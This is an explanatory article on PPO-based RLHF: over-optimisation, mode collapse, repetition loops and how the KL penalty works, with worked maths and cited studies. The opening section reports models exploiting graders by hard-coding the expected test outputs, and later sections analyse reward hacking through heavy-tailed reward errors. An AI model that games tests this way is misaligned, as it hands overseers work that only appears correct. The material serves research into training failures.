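Lambert argues that over-optimisation is unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is a learned model. PPO has much less to exploit when the reward comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known solution. If the solution is 42, a response that answers 41 gets no reward, however long, confident or well formatted it is and whatever stock phrases it contains.

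Such programs can still have loopholes. If a coding task has five fixed tests, a model can pass them by hard-coding the five expected outputs instead of solving the problem. Lambert notes that models trained on coding and other automatically checked tasks do exploit graders and testing tools.

Anything a program doesn't check also has no effect on the reward. A correct solution in 300 clear words earns the same reward as one that takes 3,000 words and restates every step. A biased reward model might score the longer solution higher, but the program neither rewards nor penalises the padding. For the same reason, R1-Zero could mix languages in its reasoning without losing any reward.

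## Why does PPO concentrate on a few phrasings, and when does that become a loop?

PPO can narrow a model's range of phrasings even when the reward has no errors to exploit, because its objective doesn't reward variety and it mostly samples phrasings the model already tends to write. Loops are a separate problem that occurs when the model is more likely to repeat a phrase than to move on. They are common in some models whose last training stage was supervised.

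### Covering every example or maximising one score

Suppose a prompt has three acceptable answers, A, B and C. Each appears equally often in the SFT examples, and a reward model scores them 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1. The table shows how four policies do on each objective.

| Probability of A, B and C | Cross-entropy loss (lower is better) | Expected reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 | 1.033 |
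| 10%, 10%, 80% | 1.61 | 1.080 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 3.08 | 1.098 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | infinite | 1.100 |

SFT does best with an even split, and its loss grows without limit as the model neglects A and B. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, express this as an identity:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi) + H(p_{\text{data}})$$

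The entropy of the data is a constant, so lowering the loss means bringing the model's distribution closer to that of the examples.

Without a penalty, the policy maximizes expected reward by always writing C, even though a lead of 0.1 on the reward model's scale predicts that people will prefer C to A only 52% of the time.

An entropy bonus would preserve some variety. If training maximises the reward plus α times the entropy, the best policy gives an answer with reward $r$ a probability proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$. C gets 58% of the probability when α is 0.1 and 99% when α is 0.02. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) points out that standard GRPO has no such bonus, which amounts to setting α to zero. A KL penalty to the reference policy also keeps some probability on A and B.

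### Likely samples get reinforced more often

If all three answers scored exactly 1.0, every split of probability among them would have the same expected reward, and the objective would not favor any of them. Variety can still fall because of how PPO samples answers during training.

Treat each completion as a single choice with its own logit $z_i$. One step of the basic policy gradient method, on which PPO builds, changes that logit on average by

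$$\Delta z_i = \eta\, \pi_i\, (r_i - \bar{r})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. The factor $\pi_i$ appears because a completion must come up in a sample before training can reinforce it. Suppose two good phrasings with probabilities of 40% and 20% both score 1, and a bad one with 40% scores 0. With $\eta$ at 1, the new probabilities are 47%, 22% and 31%. Both good phrasings gain, but the one that started ahead extends its lead.

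Random variation in sampling continues the narrowing after the bad phrasing has gone. Suppose two equally good phrasings each have a probability of 50% and every sample earns a reward of 1. With $\eta$ at 0.5, whichever phrasing is sampled first rises to 62%, and the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.66 nats. SFT would tend to correct this shift, because its examples would still show both phrasings equally often. In reinforcement learning, nothing restores the even split, because the next sample is drawn from the new 62/38 distribution.

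*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this drift occurs in a simplified setting. The model has to write a route between two points in a network, and any valid route earns a reward of 1, with no KL penalty. Once the model has stopped choosing invalid steps, further updates never make its choice among the valid ones more even on average. In an experiment with a very small transformer, the number of different correct routes the model wrote kept falling after training accuracy had reached 100%. By the end, it wrote only one route for each pair of points.

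Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for entropy, under a condition on how entropy changes along each update. The result applies even when every sample gets a reward of −1. Training then mostly makes likely completions less likely, which raises entropy. The theory predicts occasional large drops in entropy that outweigh these gains, and such drops occurred in the experiment.

PPO and GRPO reduce this random drift by comparing each reward with a baseline. If every completion in a GRPO group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the reward doesn't change the model. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell less with these advantage estimates than without them. But while some samples still fail, a likely phrasing keeps its head start even with a baseline.

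### A constant reward in machine translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues tested whether sharpening depends on the reward. They applied one step of REINFORCE to each of 10,000 next-token distributions from a translation model, with a reward of 1 for every token. Average entropy fell from 2.90 to 2.85, even though the reward favored no token over another.

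They then gave the best token a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were initially most likely a reward of 1, and all other tokens no reward. Entropy fell from 3 to about 0.001 in 100,000 steps. The best token became the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable, so the policy could end up putting nearly all its probability on a token with a lower reward. In a full translation system, entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, while the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, rose only from 30.31 to 30.73.

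Choshen and colleagues suspected that sharpening, and not the reward, explained such gains in quality. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, found evidence against this when they adapted a model to a new kind of text:

| Reward | Rise in the top token's average probability | BLEU before | BLEU after |
|---|---|---|---|
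| Based on translation quality | 89% | 19.7 | 22.3 |
| Constant | 115% | 19.7 | 19.7 |

The constant reward sharpened the distribution more, without improving anything. On familiar text it raised the top token's probability by only 1%, so the strength of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Exploration also matters, since sampling at a temperature of 1.2 during training reduced the sharpening and sampling at 0.8 increased it.

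### Falling entropy in recent models

Response entropy also fell continuously in large-scale PPO training with human feedback at ByteDance, on models with about 25 and 150 billion parameters (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers found that diversity falls quickly when a model learns mostly coarse differences between answers. For reasoning models, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that larger falls in entropy go with poorer calibration, meaning the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well.

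*UloRL* (2025) connects the decline in entropy to tokens that are already likely. Entropy gradually fell in three models during ordinary reinforcement learning, but it rose when training excluded tokens that the model already gave a probability above 99% in successful answers. Reinforcing a near-certain token barely changes the answer, but it takes probability from the few remaining alternatives.

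Reinforcing an unlikely token can instead increase entropy. With two possible tokens, raising the probability of the less likely one from 10% to 20% increases entropy from 0.33 to 0.50 nats. This agrees with work by Cui and colleagues (2025), which *PEAR* (2025) summarises as showing that entropy falls when high-probability tokens also have high advantages.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, show that this narrowing can reduce the share of problems a model solves even when it has many attempts. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the training set, with eight attempts per problem per pass. Between epochs 5 and 20, accuracy on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts fell from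 75.2% to 70.6%.

By the end of training, 64% of the training weight was on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16% at the start. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in every attempt, its 256-attempt score rose above the original model's on difficult tests. The choice of training problems therefore affects the loss of variety, which is not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning.

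Entropy can also fall without any loss of variety among good answers. Huang and colleagues split a model's entropy into the contributions of correct and incorrect answers:

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H_{\text{correct}} + (1-\rho) H_{\text{incorrect}}$$

Here ρ is the accuracy, and $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of the right-or-wrong outcome, at most 0.69 nats. In their experiments, incorrect answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If, to use invented values, correct answers had 20 nats and incorrect ones 60, raising accuracy from 40% to 80% would lower total entropy from about 45 to 29 nats, even if neither group became less varied. A fall in total entropy shows a loss of diversity only if the correct answers have become more alike.

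### Raters prefer familiar text

Human raters may also push PPO towards a few phrasings. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found raters tend to favour responses that a pretrained model considers more likely, even among equally correct ones. A reward model that predicted human preferences perfectly would therefore still favour conventional answers, and collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias.

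Even a slight preference of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the reward is the true quality $q$ plus $a$ times the log-probability of the completion under the reference policy. The best policy under PPO's objective with a KL penalty is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + a/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}$$

If $a$ equals β, the bias squares the reference probabilities. Three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up with 78%, 20% and 2%. When β is 0.05, a bias of this size raises the reward by only 0.035 for an answer twice as probable as another, which corresponds to people choosing the more probable answer 50.9% of the time. Raters could have this bias without anyone noticing it in the comparisons, but training would still make the answers noticeably more uniform.

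### How a loop keeps going

A model can use the same phrasing in every answer without ever looping. A loop depends on what happens when the model reaches the end of a phrase it has just written and can either repeat it or move on. If it repeats the phrase with probability $q$ each time, the expected number of rounds is

$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

When $q$ is 0.90, the loop lasts 10 rounds on average. For a ten-token phrase, a $q$ of 0.90 requires a probability of about 0.99 per token.

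Squaring the two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, and rescaling them to sum to one makes the choice sharper. The squares are 0.81 and 0.01, so $q$ becomes 0.988 and the loop lasts about 82 rounds. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has exactly this effect on a choice between two tokens. At temperature 0 the loop never ends, which fits the high rate of looping that Holtzman and colleagues found when GPT-2 always chose its most likely token.

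*Learning to Break the Loop* found that each copy of a sentence tends to make the next copy more likely. Suppose the chance of leaving the loop starts at 10% and halves with each copy. The model then has an 81% chance of never leaving, whereas it would always leave eventually if the chance stayed at 10%.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) illustrates this build-up with a text that repeats the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place." A model's probability for each token in the sentence rose quickly to near certainty as the copies accumulated. This build-up happens during generation, when the model's weights are fixed, whereas PPO reinforces likely phrasings during training.

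Researchers disagree about why language models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation, neither of which requires reinforcement learning. The first attributes repetition to the training text. In support, researchers found that GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more, and they tested the cause by blocking some attention to repeated words during training. The second attributes repetition to structures inside the network, such as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

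### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives loops many chances to start. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested several open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school maths contest. They counted an answer as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. These are the results at temperature 0:

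| Model | Looping answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

The distilled models learned by imitating reasoning written by a stronger model, which is a form of SFT. A student that had copied QwQ perfectly would loop as rarely as QwQ does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra loops to errors in what the students learned. Hard problems also caused more loops. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

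One explanation for loops is that cross-entropy makes a model spread its probability when it can't tell which step is right. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and returns to an earlier step 30% of the time. If the student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it gives each of the five a probability of 14%. Returning is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, which makes it the most likely single choice, so at temperature 0 the student returns every time. In this case, the same spreading of probability that protects variety in SFT helps cause a loop.

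Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in a small transformer that had to navigate a branching network with five possible routes. It kept returning to the start and reached the goal only 5% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 20% for picking a route at random.

In one example, the small OpenThinker3 model was given a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. It worked out the number of pairings correctly, then restated over and over that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. When the researchers restarted it just before the final loop, it looped in all five attempts, whereas QwQ continued from the same text without looping.

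They also found that small errors can persist. In a second version of the task, all the routes were equally good first guesses, but the transformer came to give some slightly higher probabilities than others. Its most probable route stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the branching point, so at temperature 0 it often tried the same wrong route again.

Loops became harder to leave when just one training example in a thousand was a pure loop. With those examples, the probability of returning to the start of a loop rose towards 1 as the loop continued. Without them, it stayed roughly constant or fell.

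Raising the temperature removed most loops in the real models, but the student models still wrote longer answers than their teacher. The extra randomness helped them leave a loop but did not make them better at choosing the next step.

### Does PPO's loss of entropy cause loops?

There is no direct experimental evidence that PPO causes loops. Experiments show that policy-gradient training can lower entropy and that a lower sampling temperature causes more loops. These findings don't establish that PPO causes loops by acting like a lower temperature, because PPO and temperature change the probabilities in different ways.

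Lowering the temperature sharpens every choice, including whether to repeat a phrase, whereas PPO changes each choice according to the reward. If loops score badly, PPO should make the model more likely to leave them, even while making it more certain elsewhere. OpenAI's summarisation set-up, for example, gave a fixed score of −1 to any completion that never ended. If this penalty lowered $q$, the probability of repeating, from 0.90 to 0.50, the average loop would shrink from 10 rounds to 2, and the choice between repeating and leaving would have higher entropy.

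Sharpening a model's distribution over whole completions can shorten loops. In the earlier example with $q$ at 0.90, a completion with one round has a probability of 0.1, one with two rounds has 0.09, and so on. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities reduces the average from 10 rounds to 5.3, because each longer completion is less probable than the one before it. Squaring the probabilities of the individual choices instead raised the average to 82. PPO's reward applies to whole completions, so we can't tell from a fall in total entropy whether loops will get longer or shorter.

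Reinforcement learning could still cause loops in other ways. A reward that favours repetition would cause them directly, as in the repetitive film reviews that Ramamurthy and colleagues obtained without a KL penalty. Pipis and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that their explanation for distilled models could apply to reinforcement learning, because a model trained on its own best attempts may be unable to learn the difficult steps in them.

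The study's closest comparison is between two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning model. Phi-4-reasoning was trained on another model's reasoning, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus then received a small amount of reinforcement learning. At temperature 0, they looped in 43% and 45% of answers respectively, so the extra training made little difference. But at that setting the model always outputs the most likely token, whether its probability is 51% or 99%. Reinforcement learning could have made the model much more certain of the same choices without changing this result.

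## What does the KL penalty protect against, and what does it let through?

The KL penalty reduces the reward for text in proportion to how improbable that text is under the reference policy. It works best against long stretches of garbled text. It is much weaker against a rare completion with a very high score, does little to keep the model producing a variety of good answers, and probably does little to stop a repetitive loop once one has begun.

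### The policy that the penalised objective favours

The penalised objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, both of its parts are averages over the policy's own completions, so they fit into one expression:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each completion by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

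$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The last two terms in the bracket equal $-\log \pi^*(y) - \log Z$. Substituting them gives an identity that appears in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026):

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

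$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which Lambert calls the reward-tilted reference in *Lecture 10*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two completions under this policy, which makes $Z$ cancel:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

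Each point of reward that one completion has over another raises its log-odds against the other by $1/\beta$ nats. With β at 0.05, that is 20 nats per point, which multiplies the odds by about 485 million. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving β.

### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, a belief about what good text looks like before seeing any rewards. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the updated belief.

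Suppose the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and that this probability is 90% for one completion and 45% for another. With a KL coefficient of β = 1, this evidence doubles the odds of the first against the second, and the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is exactly the distribution of reference completions given that they are inoffensive. At β = 0.1, the factor of 2 becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, as if ten independent tests had all given the same result. At β = 0.05, the evidence counts twenty times, and so does any mistake the reward model makes about a completion.

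Without the KL penalty, the reference model no longer acts as a prior, and the best policy produces only the highest-scoring completion. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, so the problem is separate from over-optimisation. They argue that the penalty preserves fluency and variety because it turns reward maximisation into matching a distribution.

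*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty provably prevents mode collapse. The proof shows that every answer with nonzero probability under the reference policy keeps nonzero probability under $\pi^*$, but that probability can be too small for the answer ever to appear in practice.

The Bayesian reading also distinguishes a bad target $\pi^*$ from a failure in training to reach a good one. PPO runs usually stop well short of $\pi^*$, so the calculations below show what the objective favors, not what a particular run will produce.

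### A rare answer with a high score

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference policy gives a good answer a probability of 0.5, a plain one 0.4999 and a degenerate one 0.0001. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3, so it is badly wrong about the degenerate answer. The table shows $\pi^*$ and its divergence from the reference policy for several values of β.

| β | Good | Plain | Degenerate | KL divergence (nats) |
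|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 26.9% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 87.2% | 11.8% | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| 0.235 | 49.8% | 0.7% | 49.5% | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | 18.5% | 0.1% | 81.4% | 7.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | under one in a billion | 99.999% | 9.2 |

At β = 1, the penalty keeps the degenerate answer very rare, but the policy still writes the plain answer more than a quarter of the time. Lowering β to 0.5 helps the good answer. Lowering it further helps the degenerate one more, because its lead of 2 points is now worth more than its low reference probability costs. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula gives the value of β at which the two are equally likely:

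$$\beta = \frac{3 - 1}{\log(0.5 / 0.0001)} = \frac{2}{8.52} \approx 0.235$$

When β drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the share of completions that give the degenerate answer jumps from 1% to 80%.

The divergence cannot exceed 9.2 nats here. A policy that always writes the same answer has a divergence of minus the log of that answer's reference probability, which for the degenerate answer is log 10,000, or 9.2. At β = 0.05, the penalty for writing the degenerate answer every time is only 0.46 points, while its reward is 2 points higher than the good answer's. Someone watching the KL divergence during training might not see 9.2 nats as a problem, since the main policy in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study was 14 nats from its SFT model.

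The degenerate answer is rare, but that gives little protection during a long run. If every prompt had one such answer, a run of 2 million completions would sample about 200 of them even at the initial policy's rate, and PPO would reinforce each one.

### Slight preferences become near-certainties

Even when the reward model is right, the penalty may not preserve much variety. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two completions on which people disagree. If a share $p$ of raters prefers the first, a reward model that fits them perfectly gives it a lead of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Putting this lead into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

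$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$. When the reference policy finds the two completions equally likely, the results are:

| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 / 48 | 52 / 48 | 69 / 31 | 83 / 17 |
| 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 98 / 2 | 99.97 / 0.03 |
| 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 99.9999 / 0.0001 | practically 100 / 0 |

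At β = 1, the policy's outputs split the same way as the raters' preferences. Slocum and colleagues say that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, where the policy almost always produces what a modest majority prefers. They suggest that it would also settle on one of two synonyms even if people barely cared which. That is true at β = 0.01, where a 52/48 preference becomes a 99.97/0.03 split, but at β = 0.1 the policy still uses both words. If raters are split exactly evenly, the policy uses the two synonyms in the same proportion as the reference policy.

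This may help explain why Kirk and colleagues' smallest PPO model lost so much variety when trained with a reward model no better than chance. At their β of 0.05, a reward 0.2 higher multiplies a summary's odds by 55, whether the difference reflects quality or noise.

Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself for the loss, because it does two jobs with one coefficient:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)]$$

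The entropy term pushes the policy towards variety, and the other term pushes it towards whatever is most likely under the reference policy. Suppose two answers have equal rewards and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The entropy term alone would lead to an even split, and the other term alone would lead the policy to write the first answer every time, but together they lead to the same 90/10 split as the reference policy.

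Removing the penalty would therefore also remove protection for variety. But raising β to get more variety also pulls the policy back towards the reference, including its flaws. Slocum and colleagues' method weights the term for variety and the term for closeness to the reference separately.

### Does reverse KL cause the narrowing?

The penalty in PPO is a reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's samples. The penalty is large when the policy writes things the reference policy wouldn't, but dropping one of the reference's usual answers adds little to it. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference's samples and becomes very large if the policy stops producing something the reference often writes. Reverse KL is commonly called mode-seeking, and forward KL mass-covering.

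*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) names reverse KL as a primary cause of diversity loss in reasoning models. Models trained with standard methods could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before training, and forward KL did better. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li and colleagues, a different group) also blames reverse KL. It argues that reinforcement learning without an entropy bonus minimises reverse KL to a target that puts all its probability on the best answer. But a policy that matched this target would write only that answer, whichever divergence it was trained to minimise.

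GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the real problem is the target, $\pi^*$. The textbook labels for the two directions of KL describe what happens when a model is too simple to match its target. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks settles on one peak or spreads across both, depending on the direction of the KL. A flexible model can reproduce both peaks with either direction. Language models are flexible, so if $\pi^*$ has only one peak, a policy that concentrates on it is the correct solution.

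They also show that using forward KL as the penalty gives a different optimum, which isn't necessarily varied:

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Applied to the three answers above, the formula gives:

| Penalty | β | Good | Plain | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
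| Reverse KL | 1 | 73.0% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| Forward KL | 1 | 25.0% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| Reverse KL | 0.2 | 18.5% | 0.1% | 81.4% |
| Forward KL | 0.2 | 5.0% | 3.3% | 91.7% |

At β = 0.2, forward KL keeps the plain answer in use. But it barely penalizes outputs that the reference policy almost never produces, so the degenerate answer still dominates even at β = 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) similarly concludes that forward KL is vulnerable to excessive rewards and that reverse KL also fails to prevent collapse.

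The experiments in *The Choice of Divergence* don't isolate the effect of the KL's direction. Models trained with no KL penalty also solved fewer problems over many attempts, so reverse KL can't be necessary for the decline. The forward-KL method also differs in using the starting model's saved answers and in applying the divergence only to problems that model already solved reliably. In effect, the model keeps practising its old correct answers while it learns new ones, which could preserve variety by itself. When *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two directions on maths with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reverse KL worked better, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful.

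An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the target isn't the whole explanation either. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing only one of the two numbers. That number was usually 1, which the original model already favoured, and otherwise 2.

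By the ratio formula, when 1 and 2 earn equal rewards, the optimal policy gives them the same odds against each other as the reference policy does, whatever β is. The runs that settled on 2 therefore can't be explained by the optimum, but they can be explained by random drift in sampling. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) also proves that, in a simplified model with no KL penalty, the most likely of several equally rewarded solutions eventually ends up with all the probability.

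The evidence therefore suggests that outputs narrow because the target is already narrow and because the training process drifts. There is weaker evidence that reverse KL itself is to blame. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure towards narrowing to maximising expected reward, which a KL penalty can only oppose.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

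The degenerate answer won because its score was high enough to outweigh the KL penalty for its rarity. Whether such answers exist in practice depends on how quickly the reward model's errors grow as completions become rarer.

The penalty for always writing a particular completion grows with the log of its rarity. It is 10β for a completion that the reference policy writes once in 22,000 samples, and 20β for one it writes once in 485 million. If scores follow a normal distribution, the reference policy scores at least 3.9 standard deviations above its average once in 22,000 samples, and at least 5.9 above once in 485 million. The penalty doubles while the margin above the average grows by only about half, so for very rare completions the higher score no longer makes up for the penalty.

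Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution than in a light-tailed one. Suppose the chance that a score exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1. The reference policy then exceeds a score of 28 about once in 22,000 samples and a score of 786 about once in 485 million. As training shifts the policy toward these rare samples, the score can rise much faster than the KL penalty.

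Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true quality. The policy behaves like the reference except that it writes extremely high-scoring completions slightly more often. With the $1/t^3$ distribution, each policy in this table raises the average score by 1.3 to 1.5 points:

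| Score to exceed | Reference policy | New policy | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |

If those extreme scores are all errors, the policy has gained reward by occasionally writing useless text. A small KL divergence and a rising reward together are therefore not evidence of better text. But the result doesn't describe a model that loops or writes gibberish most of the time. A reader would hardly notice a difference between the last policy in the table and the SFT model, because 999 of the policy's 1,000 completions are like the SFT model's.

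Kwa and colleagues prove a more favorable result for errors that are light-tailed, as in a normal distribution, and independent of true quality. Lowering β can then raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

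In a search for token sequences that the larger model would overrate, the highest-scoring one got 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. But the Llama model gave it such a low probability that using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats to the KL divergence while raising the average reward by about 0.02. The KL penalty would easily prevent this. A stronger search might find worse examples.

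Light-tailed errors aren't enough to make a reward model safe, though. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under heavy optimisation, which the theory rules out when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in real reward models aren't independent, because the features that earn undeserved reward can also make the text worse. The long answers and stock pleas for help that reward models overrate would fit this explanation.

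### Why loops may cost so little

The KL penalty adds up token by token, so it becomes very large when the reference policy keeps assigning low probability to the text. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that the KL penalty for degraded reasoning grows at least in proportion to its length, as long as the text departs from the reference policy at a constant share of positions. Garbled text meets this condition, but a loop may not. The reference policy may assign low probability to the first repetition, but each copy of a sentence makes the next more probable, so it soon assigns high probability to the loop continuing.

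With invented but plausible numbers, the difference is large:

| | Getting started | Next 100 tokens | Total | Penalty at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 8 nats | 100 × 0.02 = 2 nats | 10 nats | 0.5 |
| Garbled text | none | 100 × 1 = 100 nats | 100 nats | 5.0 |

If the policy is certain of each token in the loop and the reference policy gives it a probability of 98%, each token adds 0.02 nats to the KL divergence. Another 1,000 tokens of the loop would add 20 nats and lower the reward by 1 point, whereas 1,000 more garbled tokens would lower it by 50 points. The penalty for stock openings is also small. If the reference policy begins 1% of its answers with "Great question!", always doing so adds at most 4.6 nats per answer, which lowers the reward by at most 0.23 points.

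The claim that loops add little to the KL penalty is inferred from how KL divergence adds up, not measured on loops in PPO models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test, which looked at repeated silence instead of repeated words. Cohen and colleagues used PPO to train an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the pretrained Mixtral model as both the reference policy and the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1.

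Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary KL penalty but couldn't find a suitable β. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They switched to a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the total divergence for each conversation.

With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty replies. The first few used up much of the limit, but the reference policy then assigned high probability to more empty replies, so each further one added almost nothing to the KL divergence. The student stopped replying too, which gave the agent a steady supply of neutral scores. With 10 nats, the agent also gave empty replies but couldn't sustain them as reliably. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and rated the original more complex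 or unpredictable 96% of the time.

In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though the average divergence per token had fallen. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the total divergence rather than the average per token. In a long loop, the average can look reassuringly low because hundreds of tokens with almost no divergence offset the high-divergence tokens at the start.

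One explanation is that the reference policy only imitates people, and in an unfamiliar situation it can't rule out simple behaviour that people would never show. Few teachers would answer a student with silence ten times in a row, but after nine empty replies, a model can reasonably predict a tenth. Similarly, once a sentence has appeared three times, an SFT model can reasonably predict that it will appear again.

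A low KL penalty alone does not make a policy start looping. OpenAI gave summaries that never end a fixed low score, so a loop would usually score below an ordinary summary even with no KL penalty. The risk is greater when the reward model gives repetition higher scores, as OpenAI's larger one sometimes did with doubled titles. If repeating a sentence raises the score by more than the 0.5 points in the table, the loop scores higher under the penalised objective.

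## How strong should the KL penalty be, and is it still used?

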